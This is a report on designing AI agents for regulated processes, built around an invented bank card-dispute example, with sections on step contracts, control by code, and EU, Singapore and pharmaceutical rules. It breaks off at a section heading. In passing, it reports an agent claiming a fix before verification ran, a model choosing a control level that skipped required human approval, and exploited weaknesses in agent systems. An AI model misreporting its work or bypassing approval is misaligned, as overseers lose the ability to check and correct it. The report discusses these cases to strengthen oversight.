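# Bounded Steps Under an External Workflow and Autonomous Planning in AI Agents

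## Workflows, agents and who decides the next step

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, looking things up and taking actions in other systems. Programmers can write the order of those steps in advance and call the model only for the work inside each one. Or they can give the model a goal and a set of tools, and let its output determine what happens next until it stops. Most real systems combine the two. In a regulated process, it matters a great deal which parts of the work follow a preset order and which depend on the model's output.

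In an invented example, a bank customer writes in to dispute a card payment of €640. The bank's rules require it to verify the customer's identity before disclosing account data, pay a refund only after an eligibility check has passed, have a person approve any refund above €500, and give a reason for every refusal.

### Models, tool calls and control flow

A large language model takes in text, the prompt, and produces text. It cannot open an account record or move money itself, but it can produce a tool call, a structured request such as "run the eligibility check on this payment", which software outside the model then carries out. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that this software holds the functions and the credentials, and can feed the result into a further prompt. So every action an agent takes passes through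 ordinary code at least once, whoever chose it.

Control flow is the order in which the parts of a program run, including when it branches, repeats and ends. In ordinary code, a loop written to run eight times runs eight times, and a branch runs if and only if its condition holds, however long or oddly worded the input. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a model's output, which the software samples from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a different next step another time. A model "decides" the next step only in the sense that a program reads the model's output and runs whatever step it names.

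The agent loop repeats that arrangement until the model's output ends it:

```
history = [task]
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
    history = history + [reply, result]
```

Hugging Face's *What are agents?* shows nearly the same loop, except that the program queries the model at the start of each round about whether to continue. The loop in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* ends when the model replies without a tool call or calls a designated final-output tool. Builders commonly also limit the number of rounds.

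### One dispute, handled twice

Many later writers start from a distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drew in December 2024. Their article *Building effective agents* divides "agentic systems" into workflows, which run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Willison welcomed the article in a note of the same title, because most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition.

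Here is the dispute as a workflow:

1. Code checks the customer's identity and opens the account data only on a pass.
2. The model reads the customer's message and fills in a form with the merchant, date, amount and reason.
3. Code looks up the payment and runs the eligibility check.
4. On a fail, the model drafts a refusal, which code will not send while the reason field is empty.
5. On a pass, code compares €640 with €500 and puts the case in a staff approval queue.
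6. After approval, code pays the refund and the model drafts the confirmation.

And as an agent:

1. The model receives the message, the four rules as written instructions and a list of tools, and calls the identity check.
2. After a pass it calls up recent card payments, and the list shows no merchant of the name the customer gave.
3. It searches a merchant register, which shows that the shop trades under another name, and that name matches the €640 payment.
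4. It calls the eligibility check, gets a time-out error, calls again and gets a pass.
5. It requests staff approval, since the sum is above €500, and after approval calls the refund tool.
6. It writes to the customer and makes no further tool call, which ends the loop.

Both runs stay within the rules, but only the workflow enforces the €500 limit in code, with a check that must pass before the refund is issued. The agent's limit is a sentence in the prompt, which the model happened to follow. Nothing in the bare loop would have stopped a refund call at line 2. Qi and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in software repair, where an agent reports an issue resolved before the verifying program has run. They argue for control by code, but accept that a model-led design may suit exploratory tasks with no known structure.

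Line 3 of the agent's run illustrates the case for autonomous planning, because nobody had written a step for trading names. In the workflow, a lookup by the merchant's name would return nothing and the case would have to go to a person, unless a programmer had foreseen the problem. *IACT* (2025), a white paper on the design of a commercial agent product, calls hard-coded workflows brittle for this reason and leaves control flow strictly to the model.

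Workflows and agents have separate origins. Long before language models, companies described their procedures as diagrams and had software run them. Weber's examples of these older tools include robotic process automation, business process management, and Business Process Model and Notation, a standard way of drawing a process. Such workflows typically start on an event or a schedule and run unattended. Vendors have since added blocks that call a language model, for instance to draft a reply to a customer's e-mail. Agents come from research on planning and robotics. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on Hugging Face's site, explains that classical planners produced explicit scripts of actions, while reactive robots chose actions as they went. The loop in today's agents goes back to ReAct, a method from Yao and colleagues in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls.

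### Where the two-way split gives out

Part of the trouble is that sources define "workflow" and "agent" differently. OpenAI uses "workflow" for the steps a task requires, so the card dispute is a workflow whichever design handles it, and an agent is a system whose model manages the execution of those steps. Microsoft's definitions are close to Anthropic's, but it adds that a workflow may contain agents. Weber calls any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, so even the fixed version of the dispute contains several. Anyone reading a supplier's documents should find out early which of these meanings the supplier uses. From here on, this report uses both terms in Anthropic's sense.

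Systems that fit both definitions are harder to classify. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), a paper about a programming language for agentic applications, describes a program called CodeAgent that investigates and repairs software faults. Its developers fixed the phases and the tools that each phase permits. After the verification phase, a model reads the history and selects either Editing or Finished. The code contains every path in advance, so by Anthropic's test this looks like a workflow. But the model decides how many times the editing phase repeats, and Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, defines an agent as a system that uses a model to decide an application's control flow. Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, says that developers using LangGraph, his company's software for representing such systems as graphs, declare the graph in advance, but its connections can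 be conditional and the path a case takes through it can be completely dynamic.

Designs can also combine the two the other way, with an agent loop inside one step of a fixed sequence. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports such a design for modelling debris flows. The researchers first examined how engineers did the job by hand, found that some stages needed no intelligence, and placed agents only where adaptive reasoning added something. A bank could handle a dispute the same way. Code would take it from the identity check to the refund, and in a single step, "gather evidence", the model would search the payment records and the merchant register in an order set by its output.

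Chase says that nearly all the agentic systems his company sees in production combine workflows and agents. LangChain, where both he and Ou publish, sells tools for building either kind, so its view of the market may not be typical. Weber reached a compatible result by another route. She described seven forms of application built on language models, using 22 systems as illustrations, and compared them by architecture, by the point at which the user can intervene, by the number of model calls per task and by tool use. Three of the forms show the range:

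| Form | Architecture | What the user controls | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced workflow | Prescribed process | Optional checkpoints | Fixed by the process |
| Copilot | A router passes each request to a specialised worker | The result of each action | Two |
| Coding agent | Reason-and-act loop | The final result only | Open, with no upper bound |

Weber allows these categories to overlap, and she expects nested designs to become more common. One copilot in her survey, for selecting manufacturing equipment, is a router at the top level, and one of its workers is a chain of model calls. She classified the systems alone, often from vendors' descriptions, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common each form is. Its last column is still useful to an outside reviewer, because if a supplier cannot put an upper limit on the number of model calls per case, the model's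 output controls at least one loop.

### Five decisions instead of one

Several writers have replaced the two-way split with a scale. Hugging Face grades systems by how much the model's output controls the program's flow. At the lowest level the output has no effect; at higher levels it determines which branch runs, then which tool is called and with what arguments, and at the highest it starts other agents. Ou uses six levels, from hand-written code to a fully autonomous agent, and traces three decisions across them: what a step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available.

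For the bank, "which step comes next" is still too coarse, because it covers several decisions that can go wrong separately. It helps to ask who holds each of five:

- **The order of steps.** A refund paid before the eligibility check breaks the second rule even if the customer was owed the money.
- **The choice of tool.** If the system also has a tool for goodwill payments, a model that picks it can get round the eligibility check altogether.
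- **The arguments.** The right tool at the right moment does harm with €6,400 in the amount field.
- **The retry after a failure.** A payment service may time out after it has already paid, and a second call then pays the customer twice.
- **When to stop.** A case that ends with a bare "no" breaks the fourth rule.

Either code or the model can make each decision, and common designs divide these decisions differently. A fixed chain runs the same steps for every case. A router calls the model once to choose among prepared branches. A free planner runs the agent loop without an external workflow.

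| Decision | Fixed chain | Router | Fixed workflow with an agent loop in one step | Free planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Code | Model picks the branch, code orders the steps in it | Code between steps, model inside the one step | Model |
| Choice of tool | Code | Code | Model inside the step, from a short list; code elsewhere | Model, from the full list |
| Arguments | Code, with some fields filled by the model | Code, with some fields filled by the model | Model inside the step, code elsewhere | Model |
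| Retry | Code | Code | Model inside the step; code decides whether to rerun the step | Model |
| When to stop | Code | Code | Model inside the step, up to a cap; code for the whole case | Model, usually up to a cap |

In the split cells of the fourth column, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model makes the choices in between. Qi and colleagues also recommend this arrangement for open-ended work.

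Where a cell reads "Code", code controls the order of steps, but the model can still determine which branch a case takes. In the workflow version of the dispute, the model fills in the reason for the complaint and the eligibility check acts on it. If the customer wrote that the goods never came but the model records "customer changed their mind", the code will run correctly and refuse a valid claim. A reviewer therefore has to trace where the data behind each branch comes from, as well as what controls the branch.

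It also matters when the code was written. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes dynamic workflows, a feature released in late May 2026 for its programming tool Claude Code. The model writes a script for the task at hand, and a separate program executes it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* lists the script as deciding what runs next, which is correct while the script runs, but the model chose the order of steps minutes earlier. In some modes the user sees the planned phases and can read the script before approving it, while other settings start the run without asking for approval. A bank that reviews and tests its dispute procedure before release gets much less assurance from a script the model has just written, unless it reviews that script too.

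The grid treats the list of available tools as given, since a developer wrote it in all four designs. Ou's top level does not assume this. Its example is Voyager, an agent that learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them in later runs.

Human involvement is also a separate matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* measures autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The user of a fixed chain that runs unattended overnight is an observer, while the user of a free planner that must ask before each payment is an approver. The bank's €500 rule requires an approver at one point in the case, but either code or the model could decide the steps before that point.

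## Setting out what a regulated process requires

The bank wrote its four dispute rules for staff, who fill small gaps with common sense. A system needs a version strict enough that anyone with the trace of a case (the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and results) can tell whether the system kept each rule. The bank should write that version before it chooses a design, so that the requirements don't assume one. For example, only a workflow could meet the requirement "the system follows the six-step dispute procedure", even though the bank's rules don't require six steps.

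### Six kinds of requirement

Rules for a process like this mostly come in six kinds, and a single sentence in a rulebook can combine several of them.

| Kind | Form | Example in a card dispute | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A comes before B | The identity check passes before the system discloses account data | Any B without an earlier A in the same case |
| Threshold | Past a stated value, an extra condition applies | A person approves a refund above €500 | A refund above the limit without approval |
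| Prohibition | X never happens | The system never asks for the card's PIN | A single X |
| Completeness | Every case of a given type gets B | Every refusal states a reason | A refusal without one |
| Evidence | A decision leaves a record and a reason | The file shows which eligibility condition failed | A decision that a reviewer cannot account for from the file |
| Discretion | The rule wants judgement | Deciding whether the customer's story of a missing parcel is credible | No single trace can show one; reviewers compare a sample of cases with a standard |

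The identity rule and the eligibility rule both require one step to happen before another, and both need to be more precise. A check on the wrong customer, a failed check, or a pass for a different payment must not count. The bank also has to define "disclose", because an agent might load the account history into a prompt before the identity check without sending any of it to the customer. The bank must decide whether that breaks the rule, and the answer may depend on whether an outside company hosts the model.

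The €500 rule sets both a threshold and an order, since approval must come before the money leaves. As worded, the rule would let a system settle the dispute in two refunds of €320 without reaching the limit, so the bank should apply the limit to the total it pays per dispute. It should also specify what triggers the approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which is a pause at a predetermined step whatever the agent's output, from an escalation, which the agent itself starts, for instance when its confidence is low. The €500 rule calls for a checkpoint that depends only on the amount, because if low confidence triggered the approval, mistakes the model made with high confidence would go through without review.

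The refusal rule is a weak completeness requirement, because a letter that gives "bank policy" as the reason would pass. If the bank wants the letter to give the true reason, it also needs an evidence requirement that the reason match the condition the eligibility check recorded as failed.

None of the four rules is a prohibition, and none openly asks for discretion, but the eligibility check may still require it if one condition is that the goods were "not as described". The bank then has to decide how much of that judgement to hand to a model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of one method. Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of internal IT request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically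 review each step. An agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. It does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it cannot show whether Dayos sorted the requests correctly.

Software can detect a breach of an order, threshold or prohibition rule at the moment of the offending action, so it can block that action. Some completeness rules are harder to enforce. For example, the rule "every customer gets an answer" cannot be breached until the bank sets a deadline.

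The four rules allow many different orders of events. The €640 dispute includes five events that each happen once: identity check, disclosure, eligibility check, approval and refund. Without any rules, these could occur in 120 different orders. The identity check has to come before disclosure, which halves the number to 60. The refund has to come after both the eligibility check and the approval, which is true of a third of those, leaving 20 orders, of which a fixed workflow uses one.

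The bank would hardly want some of the 20 orders. Two pay the refund before the identity check, because the identity rule covers only disclosure, and in ten the person approves before the eligibility result exists. Adding "identity before refund" and "eligibility before approval" leaves nine. Nobody had written these rules down because staff would probably never have made either mistake. Each finished statement should come with at least one invented trace that breaks it, such as the two refunds of €320, so testers can confirm that their check catches the violation.

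### What current laws and guidance require

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is binding law, but its duties on human oversight and logging cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The article leaves the order of steps open, but someone must be able to interrupt a run. This is simple between the steps of a workflow and takes more thought in an agent loop that may make ten tool calls within seconds.

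The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are used to find situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor it after it reaches the market, and to monitor its operation. They must provide "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. A workflow and a free planner can both meet this standard, but the planner's log has to hold more because the code does not fix which steps will run.

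Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the timetable now attached to *Article 12*, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The card dispute probably falls outside both annexes. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, and deciding on a refund is a different task. The bank's lawyers should confirm this, and look again if the system's output ever feeds into credit decisions. The bank may still want to use both articles as design targets.

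Data protection law applies to the bank whatever the risk class. Safin and Balta read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as restricting which data a system may access and giving people rights to an explanation of automated decisions about them. For the dispute, this creates one requirement on data access and another on evidence, but neither determines who chooses the next step.

Bank supervisors have dealt with models for much longer, mostly statistical ones for credit and capital. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out principles for banks that have permission to calculate their capital with internal models. The supervisor expects them to keep an inventory of their models, grade each one by risk, have independent staff validate it and monitor it in use. These expectations are not statute and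 do not prescribe a control flow, but a bank does have to decide what to enter in the inventory. It can validate each model call separately in a workflow, whereas with a free planner it has to validate the whole loop together with its tools, which is a larger and less familiar job.

The strictest text on non-deterministic models comes from medicines manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a draft that the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission released for consultation in July 2025, covers trained models in critical applications, defined as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must not learn during use and must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Large language models "should not be used in critical GMP [good manufacturing practice] applications". Manufacturers may use them in non-critical work if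 qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs suit the purpose.

The annex is a draft and is not binding. If adopted, it would join a series of guidelines that only helps manufacturers interpret binding EU legislation, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), though inspectors expect manufacturers to follow it. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a compliance consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, reports that the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of the year.

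The exclusion of language models may not last. At a February meeting, industry representatives asked for permission to use these models in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework", according to notes that EMA (2026) published. The agency then held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions the agency put to the experts, including how far guardrails can reliably prevent or contain fabricated data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

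Singapore's framework is also non-binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) describes compliance as voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Of all these texts, the framework comes closest to recommending a control flow. IMDA suggests that deterministic workflows may suit some uses better than agents, and that where an agent must follow a set procedure, building the sequence into the workflow is more robust than putting it in the prompt. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. One oversight arrangement it describes requires approval only for payments above a predefined amount, as the bank's €500 rule does.

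The framework's banking example is a cautious design. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to turn tax filings, company reports and property documents into a draft memo on where a client's wealth came from. Predefined workflows start the agents, and each agent has one narrow task, such as extraction, drafting or checking. Staff review the results at set points and approve the memo. The account comes from the bank and does not compare this design with one that gives agents more freedom, so it is evidence only of what one regulated bank was comfortable with.

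### Whether regulation demands a deterministic workflow

Most of the requirements above do not call for a deterministic workflow, though some designers assume that a regulated process has to run as one. Articles 12 and 14, the GDPR and the supervisory principles require an outcome, a record, or a person with the power to intervene. A workflow with no usable log would fail to meet them, but an agent can meet them if it discloses nothing before the identity check, pays nothing before approval and logs every call.

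Only the draft Annex 22 restricts non-deterministic models as such, and it does so regardless of what determines the order of the steps. A fixed workflow that calls a language model to release a batch of medicine would conflict with the draft just as a free planner would. Setting the model to always return its most probable text would not help, because the draft also excludes language models by name. A workflow can, however, confine the language model to non-critical steps and leave the critical ones to code, a validated classifier or a person. This is much harder with a free planner, because its output determines whether and when the critical steps run.

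A deterministic limit is also different from a deterministic path. IMDA advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, such as an access control that prevents an agent from calling a tool at all. The agent can still choose how to use its remaining tools. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, applies such limits to a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may access and the maximum bank transfer, and hardware outside the model blocks any action beyond those limits. This meets a threshold requirement without prescribing a path. A later section explains how to build such checks around a planner.

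A stronger argument for workflows is based on validation, which means showing by tests that a process performs as intended. If the same case can take a different path tomorrow, today's tests may reveal little about how the process will handle it. Drapeau (2026) counters in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade journal, that drug makers have always validated things that vary, including biological assays and the people who run them. He thinks they need to know how much a process varies, set limits on that variation, and monitor whether the process stays within them.

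That answer seems right but incomplete, because Drapeau also explains why language models are harder to validate than assays. The manufacturer often cannot inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include its test cases. A model can give a fluent but wrong answer with no internal signal of doubt. If a supplier hosts the model, the supplier may change it without notice, and the test results then describe a system that no longer exists. All of these problems arise even with a single model call inside a fixed workflow. The workflow reduces the number of places where they matter, which is a good reason to prefer it for some steps, but that doesn't make it a legal requirement.

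The little evidence available suggests that enforcement so far concerns who reviewed the work. Drapeau cites an April 2026 warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records. The violation was that its quality unit had not adequately reviewed them. European regulators may be moving the same way. EMA's Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the comments on Annex 22 favoured an approach based on risk and use over one based purely on the type of technology.

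### Repeatability, traceability and explanation

People who call for a "deterministic" system may want any of three properties. Repeatability means the same input leads to the same path. Traceability means someone can reconstruct afterwards the path a case took. Explanation means someone can give the reason for the decision. A system can have any one without the others, so people writing a requirement should name the property they need.

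Even in a fixed chain of steps, the model's outputs can differ from run to run. Two customers with identical complaints might get differently worded refusals, or the model might record different reasons for their complaints. If a later branch depends on the recorded reason, the path can differ too. The bank should therefore specify separately whether the sequence of steps, the value in a field, and the final decision must repeat. The exact wording of a refusal letter rarely matters, but identical claims should not get opposite decisions.

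Testers can measure repeatability by running one case many times. If 20 runs all take the same path, the true rate of deviation could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate a batch of 20 runs would show no deviation about 5 per cent of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a deviation.

Traceability depends on records, so a free planner can be fully traceable even if its runs are not repeatable. Its log needs to record the model version, each prompt and output, each tool call with its arguments and result, and each approval with the approver's name. A workflow needs most of the same entries, because its code shows which paths were possible, but only the log shows which one this customer's case took and what the model wrote in the reason field.

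A complete trace of each case may still not be enough. The consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug maker whose AI tool read reports of deviations, meaning departures from procedure, and proposed a risk class for each. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When reviewers compared a few months of results, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low, though some should have been high-risk. That site did packaging, but the model had learned from a site that made sterile products. It gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were missing. The bank therefore needs a second evidence requirement for its €500 approvals, covering many cases together. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers overrule the system and how long they take, since very few refusals or very quick decisions may mean that they are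 approving without reading.

Explanation is the hardest of the three to get from a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did, which makes it risky for a bank to file as the reason for a decision. Drapeau says more bluntly that a model asked to explain itself only produces more output. PIC/S would have manufacturers record which input features contributed to a decision. That works reasonably well for a classifier with a few dozen measurements as input, but much less well for a large language model.

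So the source of the reason matters more than how well it reads. If the eligibility check in code fails because the customer complained after the deadline, the missed deadline is the reason, whether a workflow or a planner called the check. The model can state that reason in plain words, and a second check can compare the letter with the recorded result. When the decision took judgement, as with the missing parcel, there is no such recorded condition. The bank can require the system to list the facts it relied on, such as the courier's delivery record and the customer's earlier claims, and have a person decide whether those facts support the refusal.

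## Dividing the work into bounded steps

The requirements so far apply to a whole case. To meet them, a designer divides the case into pieces and decides which ones need a model. Each piece that needs a model becomes a bounded step, with fixed inputs, outputs, tools, permissions and limits. The written specification of a bounded step is its step contract.

Programmers have long written contracts for ordinary functions, with a precondition that must be true before the function runs and a postcondition that must be true when it ends. Once tests have shown that the function works, other code can rely on the postcondition without checking it again. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reliance fails when a model does the work, because the output varies between runs and text in the input can steer it. Other code can rely on a model call's postcondition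 only where the surrounding program checks it.

### The parts of a step contract

The hardest step in the card dispute is "classify the dispute and judge eligibility". Code alone can check some conditions for a refund, such as that the customer complained before the deadline and that the bank has not already refunded this payment. The model reads the message, names the type of dispute and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The eligibility check passes only if the conditions in code hold and the model's verdict is "supported".

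| Part | Classify the dispute and judge eligibility |
|---|---|
| Input schema | The customer's message; the payment's merchant, date and amount; numbered evidence items, such as the courier's record; the bank's definition of each dispute type |
| Output schema | Type: not received, not as described, charged twice, not recognised, or other. Verdict: supported, not supported, or unclear. The numbers of the evidence items used. One sentence quoted from the message. A reason of at most 80 words |
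| Tools and permissions | Read-only search of the courier's records and the merchant register, for this payment only |
| Limits | 60 seconds, 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), four tool calls |
| Precondition | The identity check passed for this customer, the payment belongs to that customer's account, and the dispute has no decision yet |
| Postcondition | The output fits the schema, every evidence number exists, the quotation appears word for word in the message, and a "not supported" verdict cites at least one evidence item |
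| State it may write | The assessment field of this case, once |
| On failure | Write nothing, log the cause, and put the case in the queue for disputes staff |

The model's output has no amount field. The refund code takes the €640 from the payment record, so a model error cannot turn it into €6,400. If the step fails, the case goes to a queue for human review, because either automatic outcome would break a rule. After a time-out, an automatic refusal would give the customer no true reason, and an automatic refund would have the bank pay a claim that had not passed the eligibility check. An "unclear" verdict goes to the same queue.

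The limits in the table are invented, but published presets give an idea of scale. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) caps six quantities for each agent: rounds, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. Its tightest preset allows 5 rounds, 15 calls, 10,000 tokens, 30 seconds, one retry and no handoffs. The loosest allows 30 rounds and 500,000 tokens. A tracker in code checks usage against the caps before every round.

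Ye and Tan (2026) note in *Agent Contracts* that a single long reply can overshoot a token cap, because the token count for a call is available only after the call has ended. The bank should therefore also limit the length of each reply. Putting the budget in the prompt is not enough, since earlier research they cite found that models often exceed a tight budget set that way. Ye and Tan also describe a team whose research system had no stopping conditions. Two of its agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

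Not every line of a contract is equally firm. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Prompt-only.** The prompt asks for something and nothing checks it. "Judge the evidence, not the customer's tone" is of this kind.
- **Code-checked.** The program tests the output and rejects or repairs it, as with the quotation that must appear in the message.
- **Capability-bound.** The step has no means of breaking the rule. The model cannot pay a refund in this step because it has no payment tool.

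A reviewer can check which level each line of a contract has reached. Existing software often falls short. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. For each call, one AI agent worked out the contract it needed from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code. Another agent extracted the contract that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked both. About 82 per cent of the calls had checks before and after them, but only 5.3 per cent met the whole expected contract. One coding tool, Codewhale, checks that a reply contains a certain kind of code block, then runs the code without checking that anyone approved it.

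Deciding what a call "needs" takes judgement, and a demanding standard would produce a low pass rate. The runtime tests are stronger evidence. The researchers tried to exploit 60 of the weaknesses they had found and succeeded with 38, and a small code fix stopped all 38. Most of the systems were tools for coding, computer use or research, so a bank's software may do better or worse.

### Patterns for joining steps

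Anthropic's 2024 article describes most of the common ways to join steps. The simplest is a chain, in which each call works on the output of the one before and code checks the result in between. A chain suits work that splits into the same parts every time. In the dispute, one call assesses the claim, code confirms that the assessment meets its postcondition, and a later call drafts the letter. The check ensures that the later call never builds on a malformed assessment. A chain adds delay because each step waits for the one before it.

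Routing suits cases that fall into distinct kinds needing different treatment. A payment the customer doesn't recognise may be fraud and require blocking the card, while a double charge only needs a search of the ledger. Routing depends on accurate classification, since a misrouted case reaches steps with the wrong tools and questions. Doubtful cases can be classified as "other".

Two patterns run calls in parallel. With sectioning, each call does a different part of the job, so one call could assess the claim while another screens the message for planted instructions. Anthropic reports that this tends to work better than asking one call to do both. With voting, several calls do the same job and code combines the answers. If each of three calls were wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But calls to the same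 model with the same prompt tend to share their errors, so the real gain is smaller and can be zero. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises builders to decide how to combine the answers before they start building. If the calls disagree about eligibility, the bank could send the case to a person.

In the generate-and-evaluate pattern, one model call writes a draft, a second evaluates it against set criteria, and the first revises it until it passes or reaches the limit on rounds. This could improve the tone of refusal letters. The pattern is worth using only if the criteria are clear and the revisions measurably improve the result. It is unsuitable for anything code can test, such as whether the letter gives the recorded reason.

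Composite tools instead run a fixed sequence of calls, so the model doesn't choose each one. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba give a model a single tool that checks stock, looks up a price and applies a discount, in that order, then returns one result. Without it, the model might call a separate tool for each step. In a retail case study, tool calls fell from 11 to 2, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for that case.

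For the bank, the order matters more than the saving. A tool called `refund_dispute` could take only the case number. Code inside it would confirm that the eligibility check passed, look for an approval if the sum is above €500, and then pay the amount on record. If a model called the tool too early, the call would fail without paying anything. The tool should return the sub-step that failed, such as "approval missing", because a bare error gives the model nothing to act on.

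Anthropic recommends first trying the whole task with a single agent, with the steps written into the prompt, and splitting it only if the results are not good enough. This is sound advice for quality and cost. Another reason to split a regulated process is that code can check a result only at a boundary between steps. The bank therefore needs a boundary before the refund, even if a single agent got every test case right.

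### A minimum level of caution

Some steps choose how much scrutiny a case gets, and an error there can remove the very check that would have caught it. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, built a wrapper for this kind of choice and tried it on staff onboarding at a contact-centre company. For each new employee, the model picks one of three levels of control over access rights: standard, enhanced or human approval. The design, called Governed APA, has four parts:

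1. Code validates the employee's record, which has fixed fields for role, seniority, employment type and data access.
2. The model picks one level from the closed list and returns it with a confidence figure and a reason.
3. Code works out the lowest level that company policy allows for this record. If the model's choice is lower, code raises it.
4. If the model's output is unusable, code applies a fixed rule instead, without asking the model again.

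Human approval is compulsory when someone with high data access is also a contractor, a manager or an executive. The rule in part 3 fits on one line, where "max" means the more cautious of the two:

```
final level = max(model's choice, policy minimum)
```

The final level therefore cannot fall below the policy minimum, whatever the model returns. This holds even when the output is unusable, because the fixed rule in part 4 follows the same policy.

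The experiment used 166 synthetic employee profiles, which the company supplied and judged realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of them. The researchers ran two small open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without the policy minimum.

| Set-up | Required approvals missed, of 43 | Unneeded approvals, of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with policy minimum | 0 | 0 |
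| Llama 3.1 alone | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with policy minimum | 0 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 profiles that needed approval. In explaining one choice, it described a supervisor with high-level data access as risky, then listed as an advantage of "enhanced" that no further human approval would be necessary. Overall accuracy was 74 per cent because most profiles needed no approval, so a bank checking only that figure would have missed the failure. Voting across runs would not have helped, since the model missed all 43 in each of three runs.

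The zeros in the rows with a policy minimum follow from the formula, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. The real finding is the result for Qwen2.5 alone, but it is narrow. The prompt told the models to prefer cautious options where data access was high, but it left out the rule that made approval compulsory. The experiment therefore shows that a model's general caution does not replace a local rule, but it did not measure how often a model would break a rule it had been given. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

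In one run with the policy minimum, code raised Qwen2.5's choice in 143 of the 166 cases, so the policy rather than the model set the level 86 per cent of the time. The researchers accept that a plain rule would have been enough for this decision. A model is useful here only if it can spot reasons for more caution than the policy requires. For example, the bank's code could set "a person approves" as the minimum for every refund above €500, while the model could still send an unusual €90 dispute to a person. Nothing in the design lowers a choice that is too cautious, so the bank would have to monitor how many cases reach its staff.

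### Valid output with false content

All 43 of Qwen2.5's failures passed validation. Each output was well-formed, gave a level from the list, and included a reason and a confidence figure (0.85 in the published example). A schema restricts what an answer can look like. In the dispute, it limits the model to the five types, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

The other postconditions in the contract catch more errors, though each has a limit. Suppose the customer writes, "The parcel never came. I complained, and a week later a neighbour brought it round, smashed." The model returns the type "not received" and quotes "The parcel never came." The type is allowed and the quotation is exact, but the answer is wrong. Code could compare the type with the courier's record and flag the case if the record shows a delivery. This check works because the record comes from outside the model.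 A second field written by the same model, such as its confidence, is much weaker evidence.

If no independent record exists, someone has to read the message. Bank staff can read every case the model marks "not supported", because an error there hurts the customer, and a random sample of the rest.

### Stages that follow the rulebook

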